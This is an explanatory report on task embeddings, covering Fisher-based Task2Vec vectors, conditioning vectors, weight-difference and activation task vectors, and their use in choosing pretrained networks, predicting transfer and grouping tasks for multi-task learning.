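# Task embeddings: how a task is turned into a vector, what the vector captures, and its use in multi-task learning, model editing and interpretability

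## What a task embedding is and the four ways to make one

A task embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a task, such as sorting photographs of rodents by species or translating English words into French. The idea borrows from word embeddings, which assign vectors to words so that words with related meanings lie close together. Researchers first built task embeddings mainly to measure how similar two tasks are. Some of the vectors they built also turned out to make a model perform the task when added to it.

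There are four main ways to build a task embedding. A researcher can measure how sensitive a fixed network is to the task, or train a vector as an extra input to a network that many tasks share. They can also subtract a model's weights before training on the task from its weights afterwards, or read the vector out of a language model while it works from examples. The vectors can differ in length by a factor of more than a million, and they support quite different claims about what a model can do.

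### Two senses of "task"

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task as a dataset together with a loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's predictions are. *Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) uses the same definition for images. One of its tasks is to classify rodent species in pictures from iNaturalist, a wildlife collection. Under this definition, changing either the images or the labels makes a new task. *Task2Vec*'s iNaturalist tasks use separate sets of pictures, while its fashion tasks share the same clothing photographs and differ only in whether the label records colour, material or style.

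In the other sense, a task is an unstated rule that the model has to infer from examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, describe a language model that receives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and answers "Yellow". Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, make this sense precise with small models trained on artificial data. In one experiment, each training sequence consists of rolls of a biased six-sided die. The task is the set of six probabilities behind the rolls, which the model is never shown.

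In the first sense, a set of English-French word pairs is part of the task itself, including any odd vocabulary and mislabelled pairs, while in the second it is only evidence about the task. If medical terms replace cooking terms in the pairs, an embedding built on the first sense may reasonably change, but one built on the second should not.

### How a model comes to perform a task

Engineers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for each task rather than train a network from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned from a large general collection of images or text. Fine-tuning continues its training on the new task's data, which changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks at once.

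Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, but there are lighter methods. A LoRA adapter keeps each weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The model then computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but if $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the two together have only 65,536. A soft prompt keeps all the weights frozen and trains a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the input, where words would normally go. In-context learning involves no training. The user puts instructions or a few demonstrations (input-output pairs) in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern.

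Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a hidden state for each one, a vector that every layer updates. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on that token alone, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head, which brings in information from other tokens. After the last layer, a decoder turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. LLaMA 7B, a model with about seven billion weights that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers with 32 heads each and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Because the formula adds vectors of equal length,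 an experimenter can perform an injection partway through a run, which means adding another vector to the hidden state or overwriting the hidden state altogether.

### Why tasks have to be comparable

Meta-learning finds patterns across tasks, rather than across the examples of a single task, so that experience with a thousand tasks helps with the next. Raw datasets are hard to use for this because they differ in size and number of labels. If each task is represented as a vector in a shared space, a second model can take tasks as inputs.

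That second model can be used to select a pretrained network, predict performance or generate a model's weights. For selection, Achille and colleagues embedded 1,460 image tasks and then learned positions for pretrained networks in the same space, so that the network nearest to a new task is the one to start from. For prediction, *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents* (2023) estimates how well an agent will do on an unfamiliar task from its results on a small set of other tasks. For generation, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, list two systems, SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA, that produce a LoRA adapter from a long text. In principle, a task embedding could replace the text.

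Task vectors can be compared or combined only if they have the same length and each position means the same thing in every vector. Achille and colleagues point out that sensitivities measured on different networks are not directly comparable, so they pass every task through a single probe network. *No Train but Gain* (2024) notes that combining weight differences similarly requires a shared pretrained starting point.

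*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tries to avoid that condition by using descriptors of fine-tuning that can be compared across models. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Descriptors from different models fine-tuned on the same task have an average similarity of 0.473, while those from one model fine-tuned on different tasks average 0.227. So on average, the descriptors depend more on the task than on the model. But the descriptors for two different satellite-image tasks within one model have a similarity of 0.573, which is higher than the same-task average across models. A high similarity alone therefore doesn't show whether two descriptors come from the same task or from two similar ones.

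### The four kinds, with one task carried through

To make a **Fisher embedding** of English-to-French word translation, a researcher would need a set of English words labelled with their French equivalents and a fixed probe network. This example is hypothetical, because Achille and colleagues used the method on images. For translation, the probe would be a text network with a final classifier that picks among French words. The researcher would retrain only that classifier, then measure how strongly the predictions react to small changes in the probe's other weights. The resulting vector would record which parts of the probe matter for picking the right word, but it could not be used to translate.

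A **conditioning vector** specifies which task a shared network should do. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) trains one network on many language pairs and puts an artificial token at the start of each source sentence to name the target language. The network learns a vector for that token as it does for any word. This vector identifies only the target language, so the network has to infer the source language from the sentence itself. Conditioning vectors can also be used to compare tasks. *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Language Clustering* (2019) trains a universal translation model with a tag for each language, then uses the learned tag vectors to group the languages.

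For a **weight-difference vector**, one fine-tunes a pretrained model on English-French pairs and subtracts:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ lists all the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ lists them after. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) works with such differences for translation between English and four Indic languages. The vector is as long as the model's list of weights, unless training touched only a small part. *No Train but Gain* restricts the subtraction to the small adapter modules that it adds to the model. A LoRA adapter is already a difference of this kind, since its correction starts at zero.

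An **activation task vector** needs no training. Hendel and colleagues give the model a few English-French pairs, followed by an unrelated English word and an arrow, and save the hidden state at the arrow in a middle layer. They then run the model on a new English word with no pairs in the prompt and replace the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one. LLaMA 7B gets 4% of the words right without the vector, 78% with it, and 88% with the pairs in the prompt. This is one of the better cases. With Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model, accuracy rises only from 16% to 28%, compared with 60% for ordinary prompting. Todd and colleagues' function vector is a variant that sums the average outputs of a few attention heads. English-to-French is also one of their six main test tasks.

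| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Typical size | Describes the task, or makes a model perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher embedding | Labelled data, a loss, a fixed probe network | One sensitivity per filter (small pattern detector) of the probe | Thousands of numbers | Describes only |
| Conditioning vector | Data for the task, a network that serves many tasks | A learned vector that the network reads with its input | One token's vector; tens of thousands of numbers for a soft prompt | Performs, in the network it was trained with; can also describe |
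| Weight-difference vector | A pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy | The change in every weight | Billions of numbers for a large model; a few million for a LoRA adapter | Performs, when added to the weights; can also describe |
| Activation task vector | A prompt with demonstrations, an unchanged model | A hidden state, or a sum of head outputs | One hidden state, 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B | Performs, when injected during a run; can also describe |

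In their survey of ways to adapt language models, Park and colleagues instead sort methods by where the task information is stored: in the weights, in the text of the prompt, or in embeddings injected into the model's activations. Weight-difference vectors and LoRA adapters fall under weights, and activation task vectors fall under injected embeddings. Ordinary prompting stores the task as text, so it yields a vector only if someone extracts one from the activations. Fisher embeddings fall outside the scheme because they don't adapt a model. Much of the literature groups soft prompts with LoRA as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but Park and colleagues count them as embeddings because the trained vectors are used in the same place as word vectors and the model's weights don't change. This report groups soft prompts with conditioning vectors for the same reason.

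The survey also compares how many parameters each method trains for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A LoRA adapter trains about 3.4 million and a soft prompt about 82,000. Methods that derive their embedding from in-context learning train between roughly 130 and 1,000, or none. These last figures can understate the size of the embedding because they count only trained parameters. One hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers, so even a method that trains 1,000 parameters injects more numbers than it trains. The trained parameters typically determine where the vectors are injected and how strongly.

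A task embedding's small size does not determine how well it performs. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the survey lists scores of 60.4 for LoRA and 47.2 for ten demonstrations in the prompt. Methods that take their embedding from demonstrations range from 17.8 for function vectors to 58.0 for SITE. All these scores come from the paper that introduced SITE, and Park and colleagues warn against reading them as a general ranking. The scores do suggest that "injected embedding" is a loose category, in which performance depends heavily on how the vector is built and placed.

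### "Task vector" names two different objects

Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" for a difference of weights. A year later Hendel and colleagues used it for a hidden state, and acknowledged in a footnote that they were overloading the term. *Learning without training* (2025) gives the same history. The term has since been used for other vectors too. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) mentions task vectors taken from soft prompts. In *DeCoVec*, Li and Wang (2026) take the scores a model gives each possible next token with demonstrations and subtract the scores it gives without them. The result changes with every token the model writes, so it is hard to call it a single vector for the task.

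The ambiguity of "task vector" can make different results sound alike. Ilharco and colleagues report that the weight differences for different tasks, which they call task vectors, are close to orthogonal (nearly perpendicular). Yan and colleagues also report near-orthogonality, but between the hidden-state directions a model uses for familiar tasks and those it uses for new ones. Neither finding supports the other. Yan and colleagues avoid this confusion by reserving the term for activations, though they add that even there, competing definitions have sometimes led to contradictory results.

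From here on, "weight-difference vector" means the first object, "activation task vector" means the second, and "function vector" means the variant built from attention heads. "Task embedding" covers all four kinds. The distinction between weights and activations is not absolute, since *Learning without training* derives, for standard transformers, a low-rank weight change that has exactly the same effect as a given prompt. The distinction still matters in practice because an edit to the weights stays in the model for every later input, while an injection lasts for one run.

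### Three questions to ask of any task embedding

A researcher can check whether the vector predicts how tasks relate to one another by comparing distances between vectors with something measured separately, such as transfer (the gain or loss on one task from training on another first). Testing whether the vector controls a model requires an intervention, in which the researcher adds the vector and counts the correct answers. Whether the vector explains what the model does is the hardest of the three to establish, because a vector that makes a model translate might be one that the model never forms when it translates by itself.

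A task embedding that does well on one question may not do well on the others. A Fisher embedding can do well on prediction but can't be used to control a model. A weight-difference vector trivially passes the simplest control test, because adding it at full strength to the pretrained model just gives back the fine-tuned one. The informative tests involve scaling the vector, reversing it or combining it with others. LLaMA 7B's 78% score on French words is good evidence of control, but it doesn't show how much the vector itself contains. Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector doesn't carry out the task and only triggers a procedure the model already has. If so, the knowledge of French stays in the model's weights, and the vector works more like a reference to it.

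## Embeddings from a probe network's sensitivity to the task

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each of its parameters. In 2019, Achille and colleagues used it to build a task embedding, *Task2Vec*. They wanted to help someone with, say, a few hundred bird photographs choose which pretrained network to start from, because trying every network in a library takes a lot of computation.

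### From a dataset to a vector

The usual probe network in *Task2Vec* is ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its feature extractor turns an image into a list of features, and its classifier turns those features into a probability for each label. For each new task, Achille and colleagues retrain only the classifier, then measure how much each of the extractor's weights matters to the predictions.

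Write $p_w(y|x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$ for image $x$, and suppose the weights change by a small amount $\delta$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones, and it is zero when they are identical. For small changes,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{w+\delta}(y|x)\,\|\,p_w(y|x)\big)\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

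where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\;\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)^\top\big]$$

Achille and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which makes no difference when comparing tasks. $F$ comes from expanding the log-probability around the current weights. The first-order term averages to zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. The same constraint makes the average curvature equal to $-F$, where $F$ is the average of the gradient times itself. The gradients at the current weights are therefore enough to predict the effect of a small change in the weights without making it.

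For a single weight, the formula reduces to $\tfrac12F_{ii}\delta^2$. A weight with $F_{ii}$ near zero can change slightly without affecting the predictions. The labels $y$ in the definition come from the network's predicted probabilities. Many implementations use the dataset's labels instead, which takes less computation but gives a different quantity, the empirical Fisher.

ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so the full matrix would have more than 400 trillion entries. Achille and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, and then average those numbers within each filter. *TASK2BOX* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2024) later used the method with the same probe, producing vectors of 17,024 numbers.

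### Estimating sensitivity by adding noise

Gradients at a single point are unreliable when a task has few images, because the loss of a deep network can change erratically from one point to the next. *Task2Vec* therefore measures how much random noise each filter can tolerate. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the weights $\hat w$ and adjusts the noise levels to minimise

$$L(\Lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathcal N(\hat w,\Lambda^{-1})}\big[H(w)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(0,\Lambda^{-1})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,\lambda^{-2}I)\big)$$

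Here $H$ is the classification loss and $\Lambda$ is the precision of the noise, the inverse of its variance. The first term penalises noise that spoils the predictions. The second pulls every filter toward a default noise level set by $\lambda$, and $\beta$ controls how hard it pulls. Filters that matter end up with little noise and high precision, while the rest stay near the default. To second order, Achille and colleagues find that the best precision is

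$$\Lambda=\frac{2N}{\beta}F+\lambda^2I$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. With plenty of data, the Fisher term dominates. With very little, the estimate falls back on the default, which Achille and colleagues call the trivial embedding. A task also gets the trivial embedding if there is nothing in it to learn.

In practice they train the new classifier for two passes through the data, then train it jointly with the noise levels. Each filter has one noise level and each layer has its own $\lambda$, since typical weight sizes differ between layers.

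### What the vector records

Achille and colleagues work out the Fisher matrix for a network small enough to analyse by hand. It computes features $z_k=\sigma(U_k\cdot x)$ from an input $x$, then the probability $p=\sigma(v\cdot z)$ of one of two labels, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The diagonal entry for the weight that connects input $j$ to feature $k$ is

$$F_{kj}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(1-p)\;v_k^2\;z_k^2(1-z_k)^2\;x_j^2\,\big]$$

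The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so an image it is undecided about counts roughly 25 times as much. If the network is confident about nearly every image, the whole vector shrinks, so the vector's norm (its overall length) tends to grow with the task's difficulty. The norm also correlates with test error on the real image tasks.

The same factor determines which images contribute most to the vector. The embedding depends on the inputs through $x_j^2$, so it carries information about the domain (the kind of images in the task). But most of that information comes from images near the decision boundary, where the network assigns similar probabilities to the competing labels.

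The factor $v_k^2$ is the squared weight that the classifier puts on feature $k$. If a feature is unrelated to the label, a well-trained classifier gives it a weight near zero, so the feature's entries in the vector are also near zero.

The label does not appear in the formula and affects the embedding only through the classifier trained on it. Swapping the two labels turns $v$ into $-v$ and $p$ into $1-p$, which leaves every factor the same, so renaming the labels does not change the embedding. A task with 100 labels gets an embedding with the same number of entries as a task with two.

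A domain embedding, by contrast, averages the network's features over a task's images and doesn't use the labels. On iNaturalist, where each task has its own images, it produces similar clusters to *Task2Vec*. On iMaterialist, a collection of clothing photographs, Achille and colleagues defined 228 tasks over the same images, and the domain embedding groups them all into one uninformative cluster. *Task2Vec* separates them, and places jeans, denim and ripped close together even though the dataset lists them under garment type, material and style.

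The clothing result is based on a two-dimensional plot rather than a score. Achille and colleagues also ran a more controlled toy experiment that supports the same point. They made 64 tasks from a single grid of points in a square, each dividing the points into two classes along different borders. Because the inputs are identical, only the labels can distinguish the tasks. Even with a probe of ten random features, tasks with similar borders have nearby embeddings, and tasks with complicated borders are embedded away from those with simple ones.

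They also embedded tasks from Taskonomy, a benchmark that uses one set of images for tasks as different as finding edges and estimating depth. The embeddings grouped the tasks into two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic ones, much as Taskonomy's own transfer measurements had. Computing the distance matrix took about 5 GPU hours. The probe had been trained only on classification, so this is some evidence that its features don't have to come from the same type of task as the ones being embedded.

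### Measuring the distance between two tasks

Ordinary straight-line distance works badly on these vectors. Some filters have much larger values than others for reasons unrelated to the task, and the norm depends on the number of images as well as on difficulty. *Task2Vec* divides the scale out, filter by filter, before taking a cosine:

$$d_{\text{sym}}(F_a,F_b)=1-\cos\!\left(\frac{F_a}{F_a+F_b},\;\frac{F_b}{F_a+F_b}\right)$$

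In a made-up example, a probe with two filters gives three tasks the vectors $F_a=(0.20,\,0.02)$, $F_b=(0.02,\,0.20)$ and $F_c=(0.10,\,0.02)$. Tasks $a$ and $c$ rely mainly on filter 1, and task $b$ relies mainly on filter 2. Dividing $F_a$ and $F_b$ elementwise by their sum gives $(0.91,\,0.09)$ and $(0.09,\,0.91)$, which have a cosine of 0.20 and a distance of 0.80. The same step for $a$ and $c$ gives $(0.67,\,0.50)$ and $(0.33,\,0.50)$, with a cosine of 0.94 and a distance of about 0.06.

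Multiplying filter 2's values by 100 in every task would leave these distances unchanged. Doubling every number in one of the vectors would too, at least when the two tasks have proportional sensitivities. For example, if the two vectors were equal before the doubling, the ratios become 2/3 and 1/3 for every filter, and the distance is still zero.

The biological tree provides an independent check on the distances between species tasks. Tasks that are close by $d_{\text{sym}}$ also tend to be close in the tree. Achille and colleagues say the match is imperfect because closely related species can require quite different features to tell apart, and because some iNaturalist tasks have too few images for a good embedding.

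A symmetric distance is a poor guide to transfer, which is often better in one direction than the other. Training first on a broad, difficult task such as ImageNet often helps more than training on a closely related but simple one. *Task2Vec* therefore gives a bonus to source tasks that lie far from the trivial embedding, written here as $F_0$. The score for training first on $a$ and then on $b$ is

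$$s(a\to b)=d_{\text{sym}}(F_a,F_b)-\alpha\,d_{\text{sym}}(F_a,F_0)$$

Achille and colleagues found that $\alpha=0.15$ worked best with the ResNet-34 probe. In the two-filter example, suppose the trivial embedding is $(0.01,\,0.01)$. Task $a$ is 0.32 away from it and task $c$ is 0.22 away. The score is then about 0.010 from $a$ to $c$ and about 0.024 from $c$ to $a$. Lower is better, so $a$ is the more promising source. The score can be negative, so it is not strictly a distance.

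### Choosing a pretrained network

The 2019 experiments used 1,460 tasks: 207 from iNaturalist, 25 from the bird collection CUB-200, and 228 from iMaterialist and 1,000 from DeepFashion, both clothing collections. Achille and colleagues also assembled 156 feature extractors. Most were "experts", copies of the ImageNet network fine-tuned on one task or a group of related tasks. To find out which expert was actually best for a task, they trained 4,100 classifiers on top of the candidates. All of this took about 1,300 GPU hours.

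Two tests compared ways of choosing an expert for each task. The iNat+CUB test has 50 species tasks and the 50 experts trained on them, excluding each task's own expert. The Mixed test combines wildlife and clothing tasks and has about 25 experts. Choosing the best available expert for each task gives an average error of 31.24% on iNat+CUB and 22.90% on Mixed. The table shows the relative increase in error over these figures for each selection method.

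| How to choose the network | iNat+CUB | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +59.5% | +112.5% |
| Always the generic ImageNet network | +30.2% | +75.7% |
| Nearest task by symmetric distance | +42.5% | +40.3% |
| Nearest task by asymmetric distance | +10.0% | +29.2% |
| Model2Vec | +6.8% | +27.8% |

A 10.0% relative increase over an error of 31.24% gives an error of about 34%, compared with about 41% for the generic network. The figures are the same in the first preprint and in the version Achille and colleagues published at ICCV, a computer vision conference.

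On iNat+CUB, choosing the expert from the most similar task was worse than always using the generic network. Achille and colleagues suggest that experts trained on very similar tasks may be too simple to transfer well. This is plausible for CUB, where most tasks have only a few hundred images, so the task most similar to a small bird task may well be another small one.

On Mixed, though, similarity alone comfortably beat the generic network. A bad choice does more harm there, because some candidate experts come from the wrong domain. For telling warbler species apart, the expert trained on clothing colours has an error of 92%, while the one trained on perching birds has 14%. Similarity seems good enough to rule out candidates like the colour expert. Among experts that are all roughly suitable, the source task's complexity matters too.

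Model2Vec, the last row of the table, learns positions for the networks themselves. The position of network $i$ is $m_i=F_i+b_i$, where $F_i$ is the embedding of the task it was trained on and $b_i$ is a learned correction. If that task is unknown, $F_i$ is set to zero. Model2Vec trains the corrections on known results so that the networks nearest to a task are the ones that did best on it. It can therefore distinguish between two networks of different quality trained on the same task, which a purely task-based distance cannot do.

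The gain over the asymmetric distance is modest, about three percentage points on iNat+CUB and less than two on Mixed, and achieving it requires first measuring how the candidate networks perform on many other tasks. The asymmetric distance needs only the embeddings and a value for $\alpha$.

On any given task, most experts did about as well as the generic network, but often a few did far better. The choice of expert mattered most when training data was scarce. In a smaller experiment on four tasks, Achille and colleagues varied the number of training images. When there were few, training a classifier on top of the chosen expert, with the expert's weights frozen, worked better than fine-tuning the whole generic network.

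These results are from 2019, and the generic baseline was a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. Networks pretrained on much larger and more varied datasets are stronger baselines, so the same margins may not hold today.

### How much the shortcuts matter

Keeping only the diagonal ignores interactions between weights. If two filters detect nearly the same pattern, a change in one might cancel a change in the other, and the diagonal doesn't capture this. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that the loss may be small. It uses a matrix closely related to the Fisher information to score how informative each training example is, and the scores from the diagonal have a rank correlation above 0.9 with those from the full matrix. However, that test covers only the last layer of a small image model. A Fisher embedding uses the layers before the classifier, where interactions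 between filters could matter more.

The choice of probe has a large effect. On iNat+CUB, the asymmetric distance gives an error 10.0% above the optimum with a ResNet probe and 10.6% with DenseNet-121. With VGG-13, an older design, the error is 38.0% above the optimum, worse than always choosing the generic network. The gap is much smaller on the ten tasks with the most images, at 4.8% for VGG and 0.3% for DenseNet. A Fisher embedding therefore reflects how one particular network processes a task, and it can be useless for selection when the probe is poor and there is little data.

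Sample size affects the vector partly through statistical noise. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of recognising emotions from recordings of brain activity, reports that the empirical Fisher needed about 500 samples to come close to the true Fisher. That number comes from one kind of data and network, but many of the 2019 tasks had only hundreds of images, the situation the noise-based estimator was meant for.

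The other effect, which remains even with a good estimator, is that the norm grows with the size of the dataset. This happens in all five tasks for which Achille and colleagues plot it. They regard it as appropriate, since there is more to learn from more examples, and it helps the asymmetric distance penalize experts trained on little data. But it makes the norm awkward as a measure of difficulty, because a task with ten times as many images as another may have a longer vector without being harder.

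*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) recommends an alternative to both the empirical Fisher and the noise-based method: Hutchinson's estimate, a randomised calculation whose average equals the true diagonal. The paper also shows that in RoBERTa-base, a language model, many of the weights that represent vocabulary have zero Fisher information because the words never occur in the data. A Fisher embedding that included those weights would partly record which words the dataset contains.

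### Boxes for one-way relations

Like transfer, containment between datasets is asymmetric. A dataset of dog species belongs inside a dataset of mammals, but not the reverse. A symmetric distance cannot express this, and the asymmetric score from *Task2Vec* was not designed to.

Daroya and colleagues represent each dataset as a box, a rectangle generalised to any number of dimensions. The relation of box $z_i$ to box $z_j$ is the share of $z_i$ that lies inside $z_j$:

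$$d_{\text{box}}(z_i,z_j)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(z_i\cap z_j)}{\mathrm{vol}(z_i)}$$

In the paper's illustration, the dog family's box lies entirely inside the mammals' box, so the value is 1 for dogs in mammals and 0.1 for mammals in dogs. Some logical relations also hold automatically, since a box inside another cannot overlap anything that the outer box doesn't touch. A small neural network, trained on pairs of datasets whose relation is known, turns an existing embedding into the corners of a box.

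Daroya and colleagues tested this on 838 datasets built from the classes, orders and families in iNaturalist and CUB. They scored the predictions by F1, which is 100% only if a method finds every true containment and reports no false ones. The starting vectors were either Fisher embeddings or averages from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

| Method (iNaturalist and CUB) | Known datasets, unseen pairs | New datasets |
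|---|---|---|
| Five-dimensional boxes from Fisher embeddings | 79.7% | 34.9% |
| Five-dimensional boxes from CLIP averages | 84.7% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary neural classifier on Fisher embeddings | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Asymmetric cosine distance on Fisher embeddings | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Random guessing | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The asymmetric distance performs close to chance, while boxes built from the same vectors reach 79.7%. Fisher embeddings therefore hold information about containment, but extracting it takes a trained model, and that model performs much worse on datasets it has never seen. Boxes can also do worse than the ordinary classifier. On new datasets of musical and other instruments from ImageNet, the classifier scores 41.2% with Fisher embeddings and the boxes score 37.4%.

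Daroya and colleagues attribute CLIP's good results to its training on a broad range of images and text. Another possible reason is that their CLIP vectors include the text of the labels, which a Fisher embedding leaves out by design. Ignoring names is useful when they are arbitrary or missing, but the name of a species or an instrument gives a good deal of information about where it belongs. However, CLIP can handle only images and text, while a Fisher embedding can work for any kind of data with a suitable probe.

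*TASK2BOX* also predicts transfer between the 25 tasks in Taskonomy. For tasks left out of training, its best boxes reach a rank correlation of 0.48 (standard deviation 0.24) with the measured transfer, against 0.40 for a simple linear model. The inputs in this comparison are 15 yes-or-no attributes of each task, such as whether the output is two-dimensional, not Fisher embeddings.

### Recycling the optimiser's squared gradients

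Computing Fisher information for a large model is slow because the usual method squares the gradient of each example separately. Adam, the most common training algorithm for neural networks, already keeps a similar quantity for every weight, a running average of squared gradients that it uses to set the step size. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) test whether this average, which they call the Squisher, can replace the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

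At each training step, Adam updates its average as

$$v\leftarrow\alpha v+(1-\alpha)\,\bar g^{\,2}$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean gradient over the current batch of examples and $\alpha$ here sets how slowly old values fade. The order of operations differs from the Fisher calculation, which squares first and averages afterwards. If two examples give a weight gradients of $+1$ and $-1$, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0.

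The two agree on average, apart from a scaling factor, when the labels come from the model's own predictions. The gradients of separate examples are then independent with mean zero, so the cross-terms cancel. With real labels, as in ordinary training, the cross-terms may not cancel. Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different.

Li and colleagues tested whether these differences matter for task embeddings, using a test from research on transfer between language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, a text network, on each of 22 datasets and turned the results into embeddings. They then used the embeddings to rank the possible source datasets for each target. A good ranking puts the source that actually helps most near the top.

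| Average position of the best source (lower is better) | Fisher | Squisher | Largest dataset first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression, 10 candidates | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Classification and regression, 21 candidates | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Question answering, 10 candidates | 5.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Question answering, 21 candidates | 8.0 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

By this measure, the recycled estimate is better in every row. A random order would on average put the best source at position 5.5 out of 10 or 11 out of 21, so the ordinary Fisher embedding is only slightly better than chance at choosing a source within question answering.

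The results are less clear on mean reciprocal rank, another measure in the same experiment. It averages one divided by the best source's position, so putting that source first counts most. With 10 candidates, the Squisher scores higher than the Fisher on classification and regression (0.468 against 0.421) and on question answering (0.563 against 0.460). With 21 candidates it scores lower, at 0.261 against 0.312 and 0.301 against 0.350 respectively. Li and colleagues note that many sources help about equally, which makes the rankings noisy, and they don't claim that either estimate is better overall. The Fisher calculations took about 51,900 seconds, or more than 14 hours, while loading Adam's averages for the Squisher took less than a tenth of a second.

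The shortcut requires those averages, which people rarely include when they release a trained model. It also requires training the feature weights. The original *Task2Vec* procedure freezes those weights while the classifier learns, so Adam has no gradients to average for them. The shortcut therefore suits someone who has already fine-tuned a whole model on every task, though a fixed probe was meant to avoid much of that work.

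## Predicting transfer and choosing which tasks to train together

When a task has few labelled examples, training first on another task with plenty of data might help, make no difference or do harm. Transfer from one task to another can differ from transfer the other way, so $n$ tasks give $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs to try. To train tasks together in one network, one could choose any non-empty subset of them, which gives $2^n-1$ possible groups. For 33 tasks, that makes 1,056 pairs and about 8.6 billion groups.

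Task embeddings offer a quicker way to predict transfer. A researcher computes one vector per task and then compares the vectors, which takes almost no compute. This works only if closeness between vectors predicts how much one task helps another. A very large or difficult source task may help nearly every target, similar or not, so choosing by embedding also has to work better than picking the largest dataset.

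### Measuring every transfer

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured transfer directly among 26 vision tasks in *Taskonomy*, from finding edges to classifying scenes. They collected 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings, with labels for every task on every image. All the networks therefore trained on the same images, so differences in the images could not explain differences in transfer.

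They first trained one network per source task, with an encoder that turns the image into a representation and a decoder that turns the representation into an answer. They then froze the encoder and trained a small readout on top of it for each target task, using 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks had. The readout had to be small because a large one with plenty of data could compute the answer from almost any representation, so its success would reveal little about the source.

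Errors in depth and errors in scene labels have different units, so Zamir and colleagues compared sources in pairs. For each target, they divided the share of test images on which source $i$ gave a better result than source $j$ by the share on which it gave a worse one. If source $i$ is better on 80% of the images and worse on the rest, the ratio is 4. The principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios gives each source one score for that target. An optimiser then selects which tasks get full labelled datasets, given a limit on how many can, and which sources to use for the rest. For a set of 10 tasks, this reduced the labelled data needed by about two-thirds with nearly the same performance.

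Transfer worked better from surface normals (the direction each surface faces) to depth than from depth to normals, which is surprising because normals are a derivative of depth. A symmetric similarity score would give both directions the same value.

*Taskonomy* requires a training run for every pair of tasks. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) avoids this by comparing the feature maps of networks trained on each task. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as orders of magnitude faster. The method still needs one trained network per task, but that network's features serve as the task embedding.

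### Joint training is a different problem

A good source task for transfer is not necessarily a good partner for joint training. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) reports notable differences between transfer affinity and multi-task affinity. One likely reason is that a source task finishes training before the target begins, while tasks trained together compete for the same weights throughout. The paper also notes that *Taskonomy*'s readouts use only the encoder's final, high-level representation, whereas jointly trained tasks can share structure at every layer.

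*Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) uses a single training run to measure tasks' affinity for joint training. The method trains all the tasks together and measures how an update from one task's gradient would change the loss on each of the others. The effect on another task, averaged over training, is the first task's affinity for it. The method then picks the groups with the highest total affinity, without training a network for every possible group. The paper proves that this grouping beats any other for convex losses under mild conditions. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, where people would use the method, because their losses aren't convex.

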